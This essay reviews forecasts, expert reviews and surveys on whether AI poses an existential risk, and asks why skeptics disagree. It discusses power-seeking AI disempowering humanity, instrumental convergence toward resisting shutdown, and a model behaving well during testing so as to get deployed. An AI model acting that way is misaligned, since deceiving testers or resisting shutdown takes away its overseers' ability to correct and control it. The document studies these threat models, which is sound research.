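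So the superforecasters' mistake about the pace of AI may have made their estimates two to four times too low by their own standards. It can't account for the rest of the gap, which comes from different views about what very capable AI would do and how people would respond. The answers from 2023 support this. The skeptics then gave a 20% chance that AI would solve novel math problems by 2030, while the concerned gave 10%, and neither group thought that solving them would change the risk much.

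More of the tournament's forecasts can be checked in 2030. In one of them, the superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and the experts 9%, that Nick Bostrom will have declared by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The cruxes from 2023 will be resolved at about the same time, and they are the better test of bias because the skeptics have already recorded how much each answer should change their minds.

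## Researchers and forecasters taken through the argument step by step

A forecaster can spend months in a tournament without reading the full case for danger, so a low estimate may still come from unfamiliarity. In two other projects, every participant encountered the argument. In one, invited reviewers and superforecasters read a long report on it and gave a probability for each step. In the other, an interviewer put the standard arguments to 97 AI researchers and recorded their replies.

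### Carlsmith's numbers

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, set out the six claims that Thorstad restates and gave his own probability for each. The claims are about AI systems that outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to see what they would gain from power over people.

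| Premise, by 2070 | Probability if the earlier premises are true | Probability that all premises so far are true |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines: such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty: systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
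| High-impact failures: some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Disempowerment: the problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: that loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith uses "existential catastrophe" to mean an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity, so his 5% isn't directly comparable with the tournament's extinction figures.

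He is unsure of the number. When he used the lowest and highest probabilities he found reasonable, the total ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. He also gives two reasons to distrust his judgment: detailed visions of the future like this one are usually wrong, and most of the people he talks to about AI risk are friends and colleagues who are also worried about it.

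### The invited reviewers

Open Philanthropy asked outsiders to review a draft report on whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk. Carlsmith (2021) published the reviews, with a summary of each reviewer's probabilities, in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* There are now twelve reviews, including one added in 2022 and another in 2023. The reviewers include several philosophers, several AI safety researchers, a software engineer and an academic computer scientist. They filled in a questionnaire and could email or call Carlsmith with questions while they read.

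Their estimates of catastrophe by 2070 ranged from 0.00002% (Thorstad) to more than 77% (Nate Soares of MIRI), with a median just under 3%. Four were below 1%, four were between 1% and 10%, and four were above 10%.

Even reviewers who gave the same overall estimate could disagree about most of the argument. The philosopher David Wallace and the anonymous software engineer both put the risk at 2%. Wallace gave only a 10% chance that anyone could build the AI systems the argument describes by 2070, but he was more pessimistic than Carlsmith about what would happen if they were misaligned. The engineer thought the systems would almost certainly be possible, but gave high-impact failures only a 10% chance, expecting small accidents to lead people to fix the problem in time.

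If people doubted the risk mainly because they hadn't encountered the argument, the twelve reviewers, who had just read it at length, should have agreed with it much more than they did. The evidence is limited because nobody recorded what the reviewers believed beforehand, and some had known the subject for years. Still, it is hard to call the most skeptical of them uninformed. Thorstad gave alignment difficulty a probability of 0.1%. His later paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), raises five problems for the leading mathematical arguments that AI will seek power.

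Leopold Aschenbrenner, who put the risk at 0.5%, is a more mixed case. In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Aschenbrenner (2021) argues that a misaligned system would appear in a world full of other powerful AI systems, companies and armies that could stop it. China and Amazon don't share everyone's goals either, he writes, but competition keeps them in check. He thinks a takeover would require one system to leap ahead of all the others, or many systems to deceive people in the same way for years. He adds that research into how likely either is could change his estimate substantially.

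In replies printed in the same document, Carlsmith denies that his argument needs a single dominant system. No one human rules the world, and people compete with each other constantly, yet chimpanzees are still at the mercy of humans as a group. AI systems could likewise hold one another in check while leaving people with no power. They might all be misaligned because nobody had worked out how to align any of them.

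Aschenbrenner had read the report but still partly answered a version of the argument that the report doesn't depend on. That supports a weak form of the unfamiliarity hypothesis, in which one careful reading isn't always enough to understand the argument. But clearing up the misunderstanding leaves open whether people and the AI tools they can control would keep up with more capable systems they can't control. Carlsmith expects that much of their disagreement is about this.

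The reviewers' numbers are also out of date, because AI has advanced much faster than most forecasters expected. If the first premise is now certain and each reviewer's other answers stay the same, the median rises from just under 3% to about 10%, Wallace's estimate rises from 2% to 17%, and only two of the twelve remain below 1%. This is only a rough guide, because the reviewers might have changed their other answers on learning that powerful AI would come early. But it suggests that some of the low estimates mostly reflected doubts about timing.

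### The superforecasters' ratings

Twenty-one superforecasters reviewed the same report in September 2022, each working alone. They took part through Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, under a $231,000 contract from Open Philanthropy. Afterwards they discussed the questions on a shared platform, where other superforecasters added forecasts, and everyone could revise their forecasts one last time in May 2023. In *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Carlsmith (2023) compared the results with his own forecasts.

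| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Invited reviewers (median) | Superforecasters, May 2023 (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 70% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 65% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 50% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 85% | 40% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 2.8% | 1% |

Not every reviewer answered for every premise, and each figure in the last two columns is a separate median.

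The superforecasters found the first half of the argument more convincing than Carlsmith, its author, did. Their probabilities for the first three premises multiply to about twice his. For the last three, they multiply to about a fiftieth of his, mostly because the superforecasters gave disempowerment an eighth of the probability he did. So the typical superforecaster agreed that powerful AI was coming and that aligning it would probably be hard, but expected people to contain the damage. The skeptics in the 2023 collaboration similarly trusted society's ability to respond.

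This pattern is evidence against unfamiliarity as the explanation. Someone who hadn't understood the case for danger would be most likely to reject the third premise, which depends on the technical arguments about alignment. The pattern is less informative about bias, because someone who wanted to avoid the conclusion could accept each premise until the conclusion was near and then refuse to go further, but so could someone who had noticed that societies usually recover from disasters.

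Part of the gap may come from different values rather than different forecasts. Carlsmith regards the last premise as largely a question of ethics, since someone who thinks a world run by AI could be good may not call humanity's loss of power a catastrophe.

The individual ratings from September 2022 varied nearly as widely as the reviewers'. Fifteen of the 21 superforecasters put the overall risk below 1%, five put it between 5% and 15%, and one answered "20% or around 0%". Good Judgment labeled ten of them AI experts and the other eleven non-experts. The medians of their ratings were:

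| Premise | AI experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 75% | 60% |
| Incentives | 90% | 82% |
| Alignment difficulty | 65% | 40% |
| High-impact failures | 14% | 40% |
| Disempowerment | 14% | 10% |
| Catastrophe | 20% | 97% |
| Overall estimate | 0.15% | 0.35% |

(The non-experts' overall median leaves out three people who didn't give a single number.)

The superforecasters who knew more about AI thought alignment was harder, but they were no more worried overall. The groups are too small for the difference between 0.15% and 0.35% to mean much, and people who know about AI don't necessarily know the literature on its dangers. Even so, these results don't support the unfamiliarity hypothesis. The very large difference on the last premise suggests that the two groups understood the question differently.

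Carlsmith read the superforecasters' reviews and changed his mind only somewhat. Their arguments hadn't moved him much, he was unsure how far to trust their record on long-range questions, and he had already taken into account that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was. He concedes that higher numbers from the superforecasters would have made him more confident, so lower ones should make him at least a little less confident. Anyone who takes a skeptic's small change after months of argument as a sign of bias should say the same about Carlsmith's.

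He also suspects that the two sides disagree more about how much weight to give each consideration than about which considerations matter. If so, more reading wouldn't do much to resolve the disagreement, because both sides already know the arguments.

### Does multiplying the steps push estimates down?

Some people worried about AI risk think Carlsmith's method makes the risk look smaller than it is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. People are reluctant to give very high probabilities, so each added step lowers the total. A reader with no opinion who answers 50% to all six premises gets 1.6%, and one who answers 90% each time still gets only 53%. Reaching Soares's 77% requires an average of about 96% per premise.

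Carlsmith adds that people may treat the steps as more independent than they are, because they fail to imagine that the earlier premises have already come true. If misaligned AI has just done a trillion dollars of damage, for example, earlier warnings probably didn't work. He also notes that the conclusion could be true even if a premise is false, since people might build dangerous systems out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. But he points out that some outcomes do require many things to happen, and a shorter argument can hide this.

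As a check, Carlsmith reduced his six premises to three and got about the same answer (65% × 35% × 20% = 4.6%). This is weak evidence, because he already knew what total he expected and tried to keep his numbers consistent. He also rewrote the premises as ways to avoid catastrophe, any one of which would still be enough to save humanity. Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, calls the report "clear, extensive, and well-reasoned" but thinks its 5% is much too low. Soares thinks survival is the outcome that requires many things to go right, as Teshi argued in the 2023 collaboration, and Carlsmith's rewording doesn't address that objection.

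The superforecasters' median answers can't show whether they were biased, because multiplying a group's medians for each premise doesn't generally give its median for the whole argument. Their median for the whole argument was 1%, five times the 0.2% obtained by multiplying their medians for the six premises. But the invited reviewers' medians multiply to about 9%, three times their median overall estimate, so the same comparison would show a bias in the other direction.

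A better comparison is between each person's total and the product of their own six answers. For most people the two are almost identical, so they probably just multiplied their answers and never estimated the total separately. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the reviewers, is an exception. His six answers multiply to 44%, but he put the risk at 65%, and the multiple-stage fallacy was among his objections to the report.

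Two of the superforecasters labeled AI experts put the overall risk at 5% and 15%, but their answers to the six premises multiply to about 0.007% and 0.4%. The first gave disempowerment 5%, catastrophe 6% and the whole argument 5%. These look like estimates of how likely each event is overall, but the questions asked how likely it is once everything before it has happened. If so, multiplying the answers counted the same doubt several times and made two fairly worried people look like skeptics.

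The method can therefore lower some people's estimates a lot, but it can't be the main source of skepticism. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament didn't have to multiply probabilities, and their median for extinction by 2100 was still 0.38%. Good Judgment's superforecasters were also asked for an estimate without going through the steps. They gave a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control artificial general intelligence by 2200 if that technology existed by 2070, which they thought 40% likely. Together, these estimates imply a risk of about 2.4% from AI that arrives by 2070. This is higher than their 1% for Carlsmith's argument, but it covers another 130 years.

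### Gates's interviews with AI researchers

Carlsmith's readers were either people Open Philanthropy had chosen or professional forecasters. To learn what ordinary AI researchers thought of the argument, Vael Gates interviewed 97 of them in February and March 2022. According to the project's website, *Interviews*, 92 came from a random selection of people who had submitted papers in 2021 to NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. The other five came through recommendations. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* (Gates, 2023) reports that the conversations lasted 40 to 60 minutes.

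In *Draft quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers*, Shermohammed and Gates (2023) report that 76% of the researchers had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. Some may have known the problem by another name, or known the term but not the argument. Still, a large share of AI researchers in early 2022 had apparently never come across the central term in the case for danger, so the charge of unfamiliarity had some basis.

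Gates asked the researchers when they expected advanced AI, then presented two arguments. The first was that highly intelligent systems won't do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The second was instrumental convergence, which Gates described as an incentive to resist shutdown or limits.

About 75% said at some point that humanity would eventually build advanced AI, and 22% thought it never would. Of those who expected it, 32% thought it could come within 50 years, 40% thought it would take 50 to 200 years, 18% thought it would take longer, and 28% gave a very wide range. (Some people gave more than one answer.) The researchers were "pretty split" on each of the two arguments.

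The most common objections to the first argument were:

- Researchers will solve alignment in the normal course of developing AI.
- Humans have alignment problems too, so AI need not be any worse.
- Developers will test systems and catch problems before release.
- Designers won't give a system a goal that leads to danger.
- Alignment doesn't have to be perfect.

Researchers mostly answered the second argument by saying that designers would choose training goals that don't create such incentives, or that people or other AI systems would supervise the machine. Several of these objections accept that there is a problem but assume that someone will fix it, and the superforecasters disagreed with Carlsmith on the same point. The objections are reasonable first replies, but people concerned about AI catastrophe have answers to all of them. For example, they point out that a system with the goal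 of being deployed could behave well during testing.

Some researchers changed their minds as they talked. Thirty said at some point that artificial general intelligence would never happen, and nine of them also estimated when it might. In the four cases that Shermohammed and Gates checked, the estimate came later in the conversation. When Gates asked 58 of the researchers whether they had changed their mind about anything, 24 (41%) said yes. That share is probably too high for the whole group, because Gates tended not to ask people who seemed frustrated or unlikely to have changed their minds. If none of the researchers who weren't asked had changed their minds, the share would be 25%.

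Five to six months after the hour-long interview, 51% said it had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. This is better evidence for the unfamiliarity hypothesis than anything from the tournament or the 2023 collaboration. The skeptics in the collaboration had already heard the arguments and stayed skeptical, while many of Gates's researchers were hearing them for the first time.

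However, we don't know how much the interviews changed people's beliefs. A lasting effect on someone's beliefs could mean that they now expect advanced AI sooner, take safety research more seriously, or feel surer of their objections. The main questions didn't ask for a probability of catastrophe, so we can't tell from the interviews whether even one skeptic became concerned. There was also no comparison group, and people may want to please an interviewer who has taken an interest in their views. Those who agreed to be interviewed may have been more open to the subject than those who refused.

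How people present the argument may also matter. Field also cites Gates's finding that machine learning researchers prefer technical material by others in their field to more philosophical writing. Much of the best-known case for danger came from philosophers, so some researchers may have met it in a form less likely to persuade them. Their preference could be a bias or a sensible demand for better evidence, depending on how good the philosophical arguments are.

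Nobody seems to have repeated either project in 2025 or 2026, and the interviews in particular are dated, because they took place months before ChatGPT's release. Among researchers who thought that artificial general intelligence would never arrive, the most common reason was that they couldn't see how progress at the time would lead to it. Some didn't know what AI could already do. Researchers interviewed now would know far more about AI's abilities, so it would be easier to tell whether they changed their minds because of the arguments for danger or just because they learned that AI was advancing quickly.

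## Surveys linking researchers' knowledge of AI safety to their concern

If skeptics doubt the danger because they haven't encountered the arguments, AI researchers who know more about safety should be more worried than those who know less. Surveys can test this with far more people than a tournament can, but they measure knowledge and opinions at the same time, so it is hard to tell which came first. Supporters of the unfamiliarity hypothesis most often cite Field's survey of 111 AI experts.

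### How Field measured knowledge and concern

Severin Field ran the survey during a fellowship at ERA:AI, an AI safety program in Cambridge, England. Field emailed 1,090 people and estimates that 10% responded. Most of the people invited had written papers for NeurIPS, one of the two conferences Gates drew interviewees from. The rest included about 100 PhD students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers who had taken part in the same fellowship.

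Participants rated how well they knew eight terms, on a five-point scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". Four terms came from ordinary machine learning. The other four came from AI safety:

- the AI alignment problem
- instrumental convergence
- scalable oversight, which means ways to supervise AI systems that have become more capable than their supervisors
- coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed

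Participants also rated nine statements, which Field based on the most common objections in 42 of Gates's interviews. The table shows five of the statements, with each group's average rating from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Share who agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
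| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The paper's title is about why experts disagree on the probability of catastrophe, but Field reports no probabilities from the participants, so readers can't tell which of them were skeptics in the sense of putting the risk below 1%. Agreeing that the risks are overstated does not necessarily mean putting them that low. The shares for the first and last statements add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of participants thought both that the risks are overstated and that researchers should be concerned about them.

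People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think the risks of AI are overstated, with a correlation of −0.23. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one answer that is associated with variation in the other, which here is about 5%. In the conclusion, Field describes lack of familiarity as "strongly correlated" with lower concern, but −0.23 is weak by the usual standards. The true correlation may be somewhat stronger, because rough five-point ratings weaken the measured one.

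Participants who knew AI safety concepts better were less likely to agree with two skeptical claims. Among those who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. Among those who knew instrumental convergence at least fairly well, 29% thought future AIs will be tools without goals, compared with 41% of the rest. But 59% of the participants who knew less about scalable oversight didn't agree that we can always turn AIs off, so most of them avoided a typical skeptical belief without the knowledge that skeptics supposedly lack.

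### How many researchers know the arguments

Field's abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share of experts who had heard of instrumental convergence. In the detailed results, 21% is the share who knew it fairly well or better. About 16% more knew a little about it, and 63% had either never heard of it or heard only the name. The share who had heard of it is therefore at least 37%, and higher if it includes people who knew only the name.

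People can also know an idea without knowing its technical name. In the same survey, 43% had never heard of empirical risk minimization or had heard only the name. It is the textbook term for choosing the model that makes the smallest errors on its training data, which machine learning researchers do all the time. Similarly, 51% agreed that self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AI, but only 37% knew even a little about instrumental convergence, the best-known argument for that conclusion. So at least 14% of participants accepted the conclusion without knowing much about the term.

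The list of terms may also measure whom people talk to. Yudkowsky coined the term "coherent extrapolated volition", and few people are likely to come across it unless they read him or writers he has influenced. Field didn't test whether participants knew the main objections to the case for danger, so a researcher who had studied them closely but never seen the jargon would have counted as uninformed.

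Still, the survey gives some support to the charge that skeptics are unfamiliar with AI safety. A third of these experts knew nothing about the alignment problem beyond its name, and 58% knew no more than that about scalable oversight. Many machine learning researchers clearly hadn't read much safety research, but these figures don't show whether reading it would have worried them.

### Did the knowledge cause the concern?

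Field concludes that some skepticism "may stem more from unfamiliarity with research than disagreement with its premises". But the same correlation between knowledge of AI safety and concern would appear if people became worried first and then read about the subject.

Researchers who have read the safety literature could be more worried about AI than those who haven't, even if reading it had no effect. Suppose 20 of 100 researchers are worried before they read anything, and half of them go on to read the literature, as do a tenth of the other 80. If nobody changes their mind, 10 of the 18 readers are worried (56%), compared with 10 of the 82 non-readers (12%). This gap is larger than any Field found. Readers could be more worried than non-readers even if reading made a few people less worried.

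Jobs create a similar problem. Safety researchers know the vocabulary because they use it at work, and many chose the work because they were worried. Judging by Field's percentages and averages, the sample included only seven or eight of them, but their answers were so different from everyone else's that they could strongly affect the results. If there were seven, and their average familiarity with instrumental convergence was between 3 and 3.5 on a scale from 0 to 4, they would account for roughly half to two-thirds of the correlation between familiarity with the term and thinking the risks are overstated. The correlation among everyone else would be only about −0.1, which could easily be due to chance in a group of a hundred or so.

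The same seven safety researchers may account for part of the difference over turning AIs off. Their average rating of 1.29 means that none of them can have agreed with the statement. The 15% is about four people out of 26, so if all seven knew scalable oversight well, leaving them out would make it four out of 19, or 21%. That is still well below 41%, but with so few people it is weak evidence. These are estimates from published averages, and repeating the analysis on the individual answers without the safety researchers would settle this. Most of the seven came from a single fellowship, so they may not be typical of their field.

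Skeptics could also use Field's reasoning to argue that people fear AI because they don't understand how it works. The most concerned participants knew slightly less than others about ordinary machine learning, and the safety researchers were less familiar with difficult topics such as Markov random fields, which model dependencies among many uncertain quantities. Field's explanation is that the concerned participants are thinking about future superintelligent systems rather than the failures of existing ones. That is reasonable, but skeptics can give a similar answer when someone points out that they don't know the vocabulary of AI safety, so a small gap in knowledge should be treated the same way on both sides.

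Participants' beliefs about AI were also linked to each other. Those who wanted artificial general intelligence soon gave an average rating of 3.4 to the claim that we can always turn AIs off, while those who never wanted it gave 1.8. Field cites such patterns as evidence for the tool and agent clusters, but some of the linked statements express nearly the same opinion. For example, people who think catastrophic risks are overstated will be less inclined to say that researchers should worry about them.

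### Field's reading experiment

The survey also included a small experiment, which could in principle show whether reading causes concern. The survey software randomly gave each participant one of four short texts:

- an excerpt from *Of Myths and Moonshine*, in which the AI researcher Stuart Russell explains the alignment problem
- an excerpt from *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, the computer scientist Bill Joy's warning about technological risks, mostly from technologies other than AI
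- an excerpt from *Situational Awareness*, in which Aschenbrenner, one of the skeptics among Carlsmith's reviewers, presents a vivid scenario for the near future
- a *WIRED* article about preventing malicious uses of AI, which doesn't mention existential risk and served as the comparison

Participants rated the nine statements before and after reading. Their ratings shifted slightly toward concern, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the four texts had much the same effect. Readers found Russell's text the most convincing.

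Discussing these results, Field suggests that people may be defensive and that their resistance supports the idea of stable worldviews. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion. If researchers are unconcerned mainly because they haven't encountered the arguments, encountering them should make a difference. If firm worldviews prevent that, unfamiliarity isn't the main obstacle. The paper's evidence for the unfamiliarity hypothesis is a correlation, and its only direct test of whether reading changes minds found no clear effect.

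The experiment isn't strong evidence against the hypothesis either. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each text. With groups that small, Field could reliably detect an effect only if a text shifted its readers by roughly half a point to a full point on the five-point scale. The consent form told participants that the reading would take less than five minutes, and only the group given Russell's excerpt read a standard explanation of the alignment problem. Few people would expect so little reading to transform an expert's opinion, even if more reading would, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

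In the comments, one reader complained that the text drew naive conclusions from a graph, and pointed out that extending Moore's law far enough would predict transistors smaller than physics allows. Another saw no evidence, only the usual drama. The skeptics in the 2023 collaboration had similar doubts about long arguments without real examples. Knowing more safety vocabulary wouldn't answer these objections, but better evidence might.

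### Risk estimates from people who had thought more

A much larger survey asked researchers for probabilities. In October 2023 AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, and 2,778 of them responded. Each participant who reached the end answered one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This is a broader outcome than extinction in the 2022 tournament, because it includes an AI takeover that people survive. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives these results:

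| What would cause the outcome | Time limit | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | None | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | None | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances | 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Yet the median estimate for the question about losing control was twice as high as the median for the broader question. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the result shows how much the wording affects the answers.

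In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal article on the survey, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compare these estimates with how much respondents had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The scale ran from "very little", for people who couldn't remember thinking about the subject, to "a great deal", for people with a particular interest in it. The median estimated probability of extinction or disempowerment was 9% among those who had thought about it a lot or a great deal, and 5% among those who had done so little or very little.

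The result is in the direction the unfamiliarity hypothesis predicts. But as Grace and colleagues point out about a similar comparison, people may think a lot about a risk because it already worries them. Field's survey has the same problem, and a larger sample doesn't solve it.

The 5% estimate from people who had hardly thought about the subject is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. It is well above the 1% used here to define a skeptic, and above the probability of extinction that most superforecasters gave after months of discussion in the 2022 tournament. The definitions differ too much for an exact comparison, but people who know little about the subject don't seem to usually give low estimates, so many skeptics must have some other reason for their view.

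An alternative explanation is that people who haven't thought about a question say "5%" when they mean "very unlikely". Members of the public seem to have done this in the tournament organizers' survey, where estimates fell sharply once people saw the probabilities of other rare events. Katja Grace wrote AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025 to answer critics of its survey. She argues that someone who means a tiny probability but feels obliged to give a whole number would more naturally say 0% or 1%. She adds that people who had thought more about the subject, and so had probably come across other rare events, gave somewhat higher estimates rather than far lower ones. Both points are fair, but they are only indirect evidence of what researchers meant by 5%.

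The link between thought and concern also depends on the question. Another question was about the long-run effects of AI that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median probability of an "extremely bad" result, such as extinction, was 5% among both respondents who had thought more about advanced AI and those who had thought less. Those who had thought more gave a higher probability to an "extremely good" result, 15% compared with 10%.

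The same article includes a more dramatic comparison that is best ignored. It reports that 71% of those who had thought a lot gave an extremely bad result more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. But it also gives a median of 5% for the first group. If 71% of the group had answered above 10%, the median would be above 10% too, so the 71% and 5% figures can't both be right.

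### What researchers made of the argument itself

AI Impacts also showed 1,322 of the researchers Russell's short summary of the case for danger. The summary covers misaligned goals and instrumental convergence, though it doesn't use the second term. Only 5% said the argument didn't point to a real problem. Another 9% called the problem unimportant, 32% called it moderately important, and 54% called it very important or among the most important problems in the field.

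However, only 31% thought working on the problem now was more valuable than working on other problems in AI, and 30% thought it was less valuable. Most of these researchers could therefore read a short version of the argument, agree that it identified an important problem, and still not treat that problem as a priority. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report likewise accepted that alignment is hard without being very worried.

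Views over time fit the same pattern. Researchers presumably heard much more about AI risk between 2016 and 2023, especially after ChatGPT came out, and the share who wanted society to prioritize safety research more rose from 49% to 70%. But their median estimate of the probability of an extremely bad result was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, even though researchers expected human-level AI 13 years sooner in 2023 than in 2022. Different people answered each time, and the 2023 survey covered more conferences, so this doesn't show that any individual resisted persuasion. But if unfamiliarity were the main reason for low estimates, the estimates should have risen as the subject became better known.

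The bias hypothesis predicts that concern will depend more on people's employers than on their knowledge. In the survey, however, researchers in industry and in universities both gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or disempowerment. A financial motive strong enough to drive researchers' opinions should have produced a difference. But people in industry were less likely to respond, and most researchers who publish at conferences have far less at stake than the executives whom Yampolskiy criticizes.

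Some researchers also attribute concern about AI to ignorance. AI Impacts asked 671 researchers how far people's concerns about future risks from AI are due to misunderstandings of AI research, and 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". The question didn't specify whose concerns, and many participants may have been thinking of the general public.

### Who answers a survey about AI risk

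Critics say that the AI Impacts survey exaggerates concern because worried people are more likely to answer it. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes several AI researchers who object to the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions because he thought many of them assumed an "AI-doomer" perspective. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and later regretted it, because the questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face ignored her invitation, and suspects that such surveys attract junior people with less email to answer and people keen to be heard. Critics also note that AI Impacts has received money from funders worried about AI risk.

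Grace replies in the FAQ that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and offered $50, so most people had little idea that extinction would come up. About 15% of those who opened the survey left without answering anything. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few can have quit over the extinction questions. Only 10.3% said they were particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, which limits how many participants can have been AI safety enthusiasts. Her best argument is that people who had thought little about the subject, and so can't have taken part because of strong feelings about AI risk, also gave a median of 5%.

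AI Impacts also looked up 369 people who had responded and 589 who hadn't. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person on the list, which partly supports Mitchell's suspicion. But this hardly affected the results, because about 59% of the highly cited participants gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all participants.

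Even a mild response bias could have made the median of 5% somewhat too high. If people who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance were 1.4 times as likely to respond as everyone else, they would be a minority of the researchers invited, and the true median would be below 5%. But even if they were three times as likely to respond, they would still be nearly a third of those invited. Response bias could therefore change the median, but the survey still couldn't plausibly be evidence that almost all AI researchers dismiss the risk.

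A 2019 survey led by the political scientist Baobao Zhang, which Grace and colleagues cite, suggests that the headline number isn't very stable. Zhang's team asked a similar question of researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML. About 20% responded, and their median estimate of the probability of an extremely bad outcome was 2%.

Bias in who responds is a more serious problem for the link between knowledge and concern. Dietterich had clearly thought about the subject, and he refused because of his views. If many well-informed skeptics did the same, the participants who had thought a lot about the subject would be more worried than such researchers as a whole, and that alone could produce the difference between 9% and 5%. Grace's argument about people who had thought little doesn't rule this out, because it doesn't cover informed people who stayed away. Field's survey was more exposed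 to this problem because its consent form mentioned AI safety concepts and an excerpt from "an AI threat model", so people knew the subject before they began.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but when Grace wrote the FAQ in October 2025, the results were still "coming soon". A new breakdown by how much respondents had thought about the subject would be useful, because by 2024 far more researchers had encountered it without seeking it out.

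### The 3% who worry most about existential risk

A still larger survey seems at first to contradict AI Impacts' findings. In June and July 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked researchers what one thing worried them most about AI (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). Only 3.4% of the answers were about existential risk, while 10.6% mentioned malicious use, 9.9% misuse, 8.8% misinformation and 7.1% job losses.

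The 3.4% includes only researchers who named the risk as their biggest worry, and others may believe in it too. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could easily be more worried about misinformation, which is already causing harm. The categories also separate closely related answers. Alignment and control accounted for another 4%, and advanced AI, unspecified safety fears and human disempowerment together for 4.6%. The five categories total at most 12%, since some answers fell into more than one.

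The two surveys' results are compatible. When AI Impacts asked how much concern 11 possible problems deserved, 86% of researchers chose substantial or extreme concern for the spread of false information, more than for any other problem. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with the wrong goals ranked seventh for extreme concern. Researchers in both surveys tended to worry more about what people will do with AI than about what AI will do by itself, but many still gave extinction or disempowerment a probability that most people would find alarming.

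O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for the probability of extinction. They think it treats researchers as if they had special access to the future, hides how uncertain they are, and excludes other ways of thinking about risk. The objection has some merit, because the answers depended so much on wording. But an open question about people's greatest worry can't show whether they consider extinction a real possibility, so it can't replace a question about probability.

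The dispute over who responds applies here too. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 people who had written AI papers and offered no payment. They report a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey. They analyzed 4,260 responses, about 4% of those invited. They acknowledge that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to answer. The AI Impacts survey may have attracted people interested in forecasts, while this one may have attracted people interested in the social effects of AI.

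O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers whether artificial general intelligence is inevitable. About half agreed that it is, and a quarter disagreed. Of those who thought it inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who didn't think so. Hype was the main worry of 2% of the first group and 10% of the second. Researchers' expectations of what AI will become evidently affect which dangers they take seriously, as the worldview hypothesis predicts. But the survey didn't measure how much researchers knew about AI safety, and some of those who doubted that such AI would arrive may have known less about how fast the field was moving. The answers also predate two more years of rapid progress.

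## Experiments and public events that present the risk to general audiences

An experiment can avoid the main weakness of the surveys by giving people the case for danger and measuring whether their answers change. Field tried this with AI experts and found only a small, inconclusive shift. If unfamiliarity keeps people calm, the general public should be easier to persuade, because far fewer of them know the arguments. *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* roughly measures this awareness. It comes from the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise awareness of such dangers. When asked to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within a century, about three quarters of Americans don't mention AI, even though "robots" and "computers" count as mentions.

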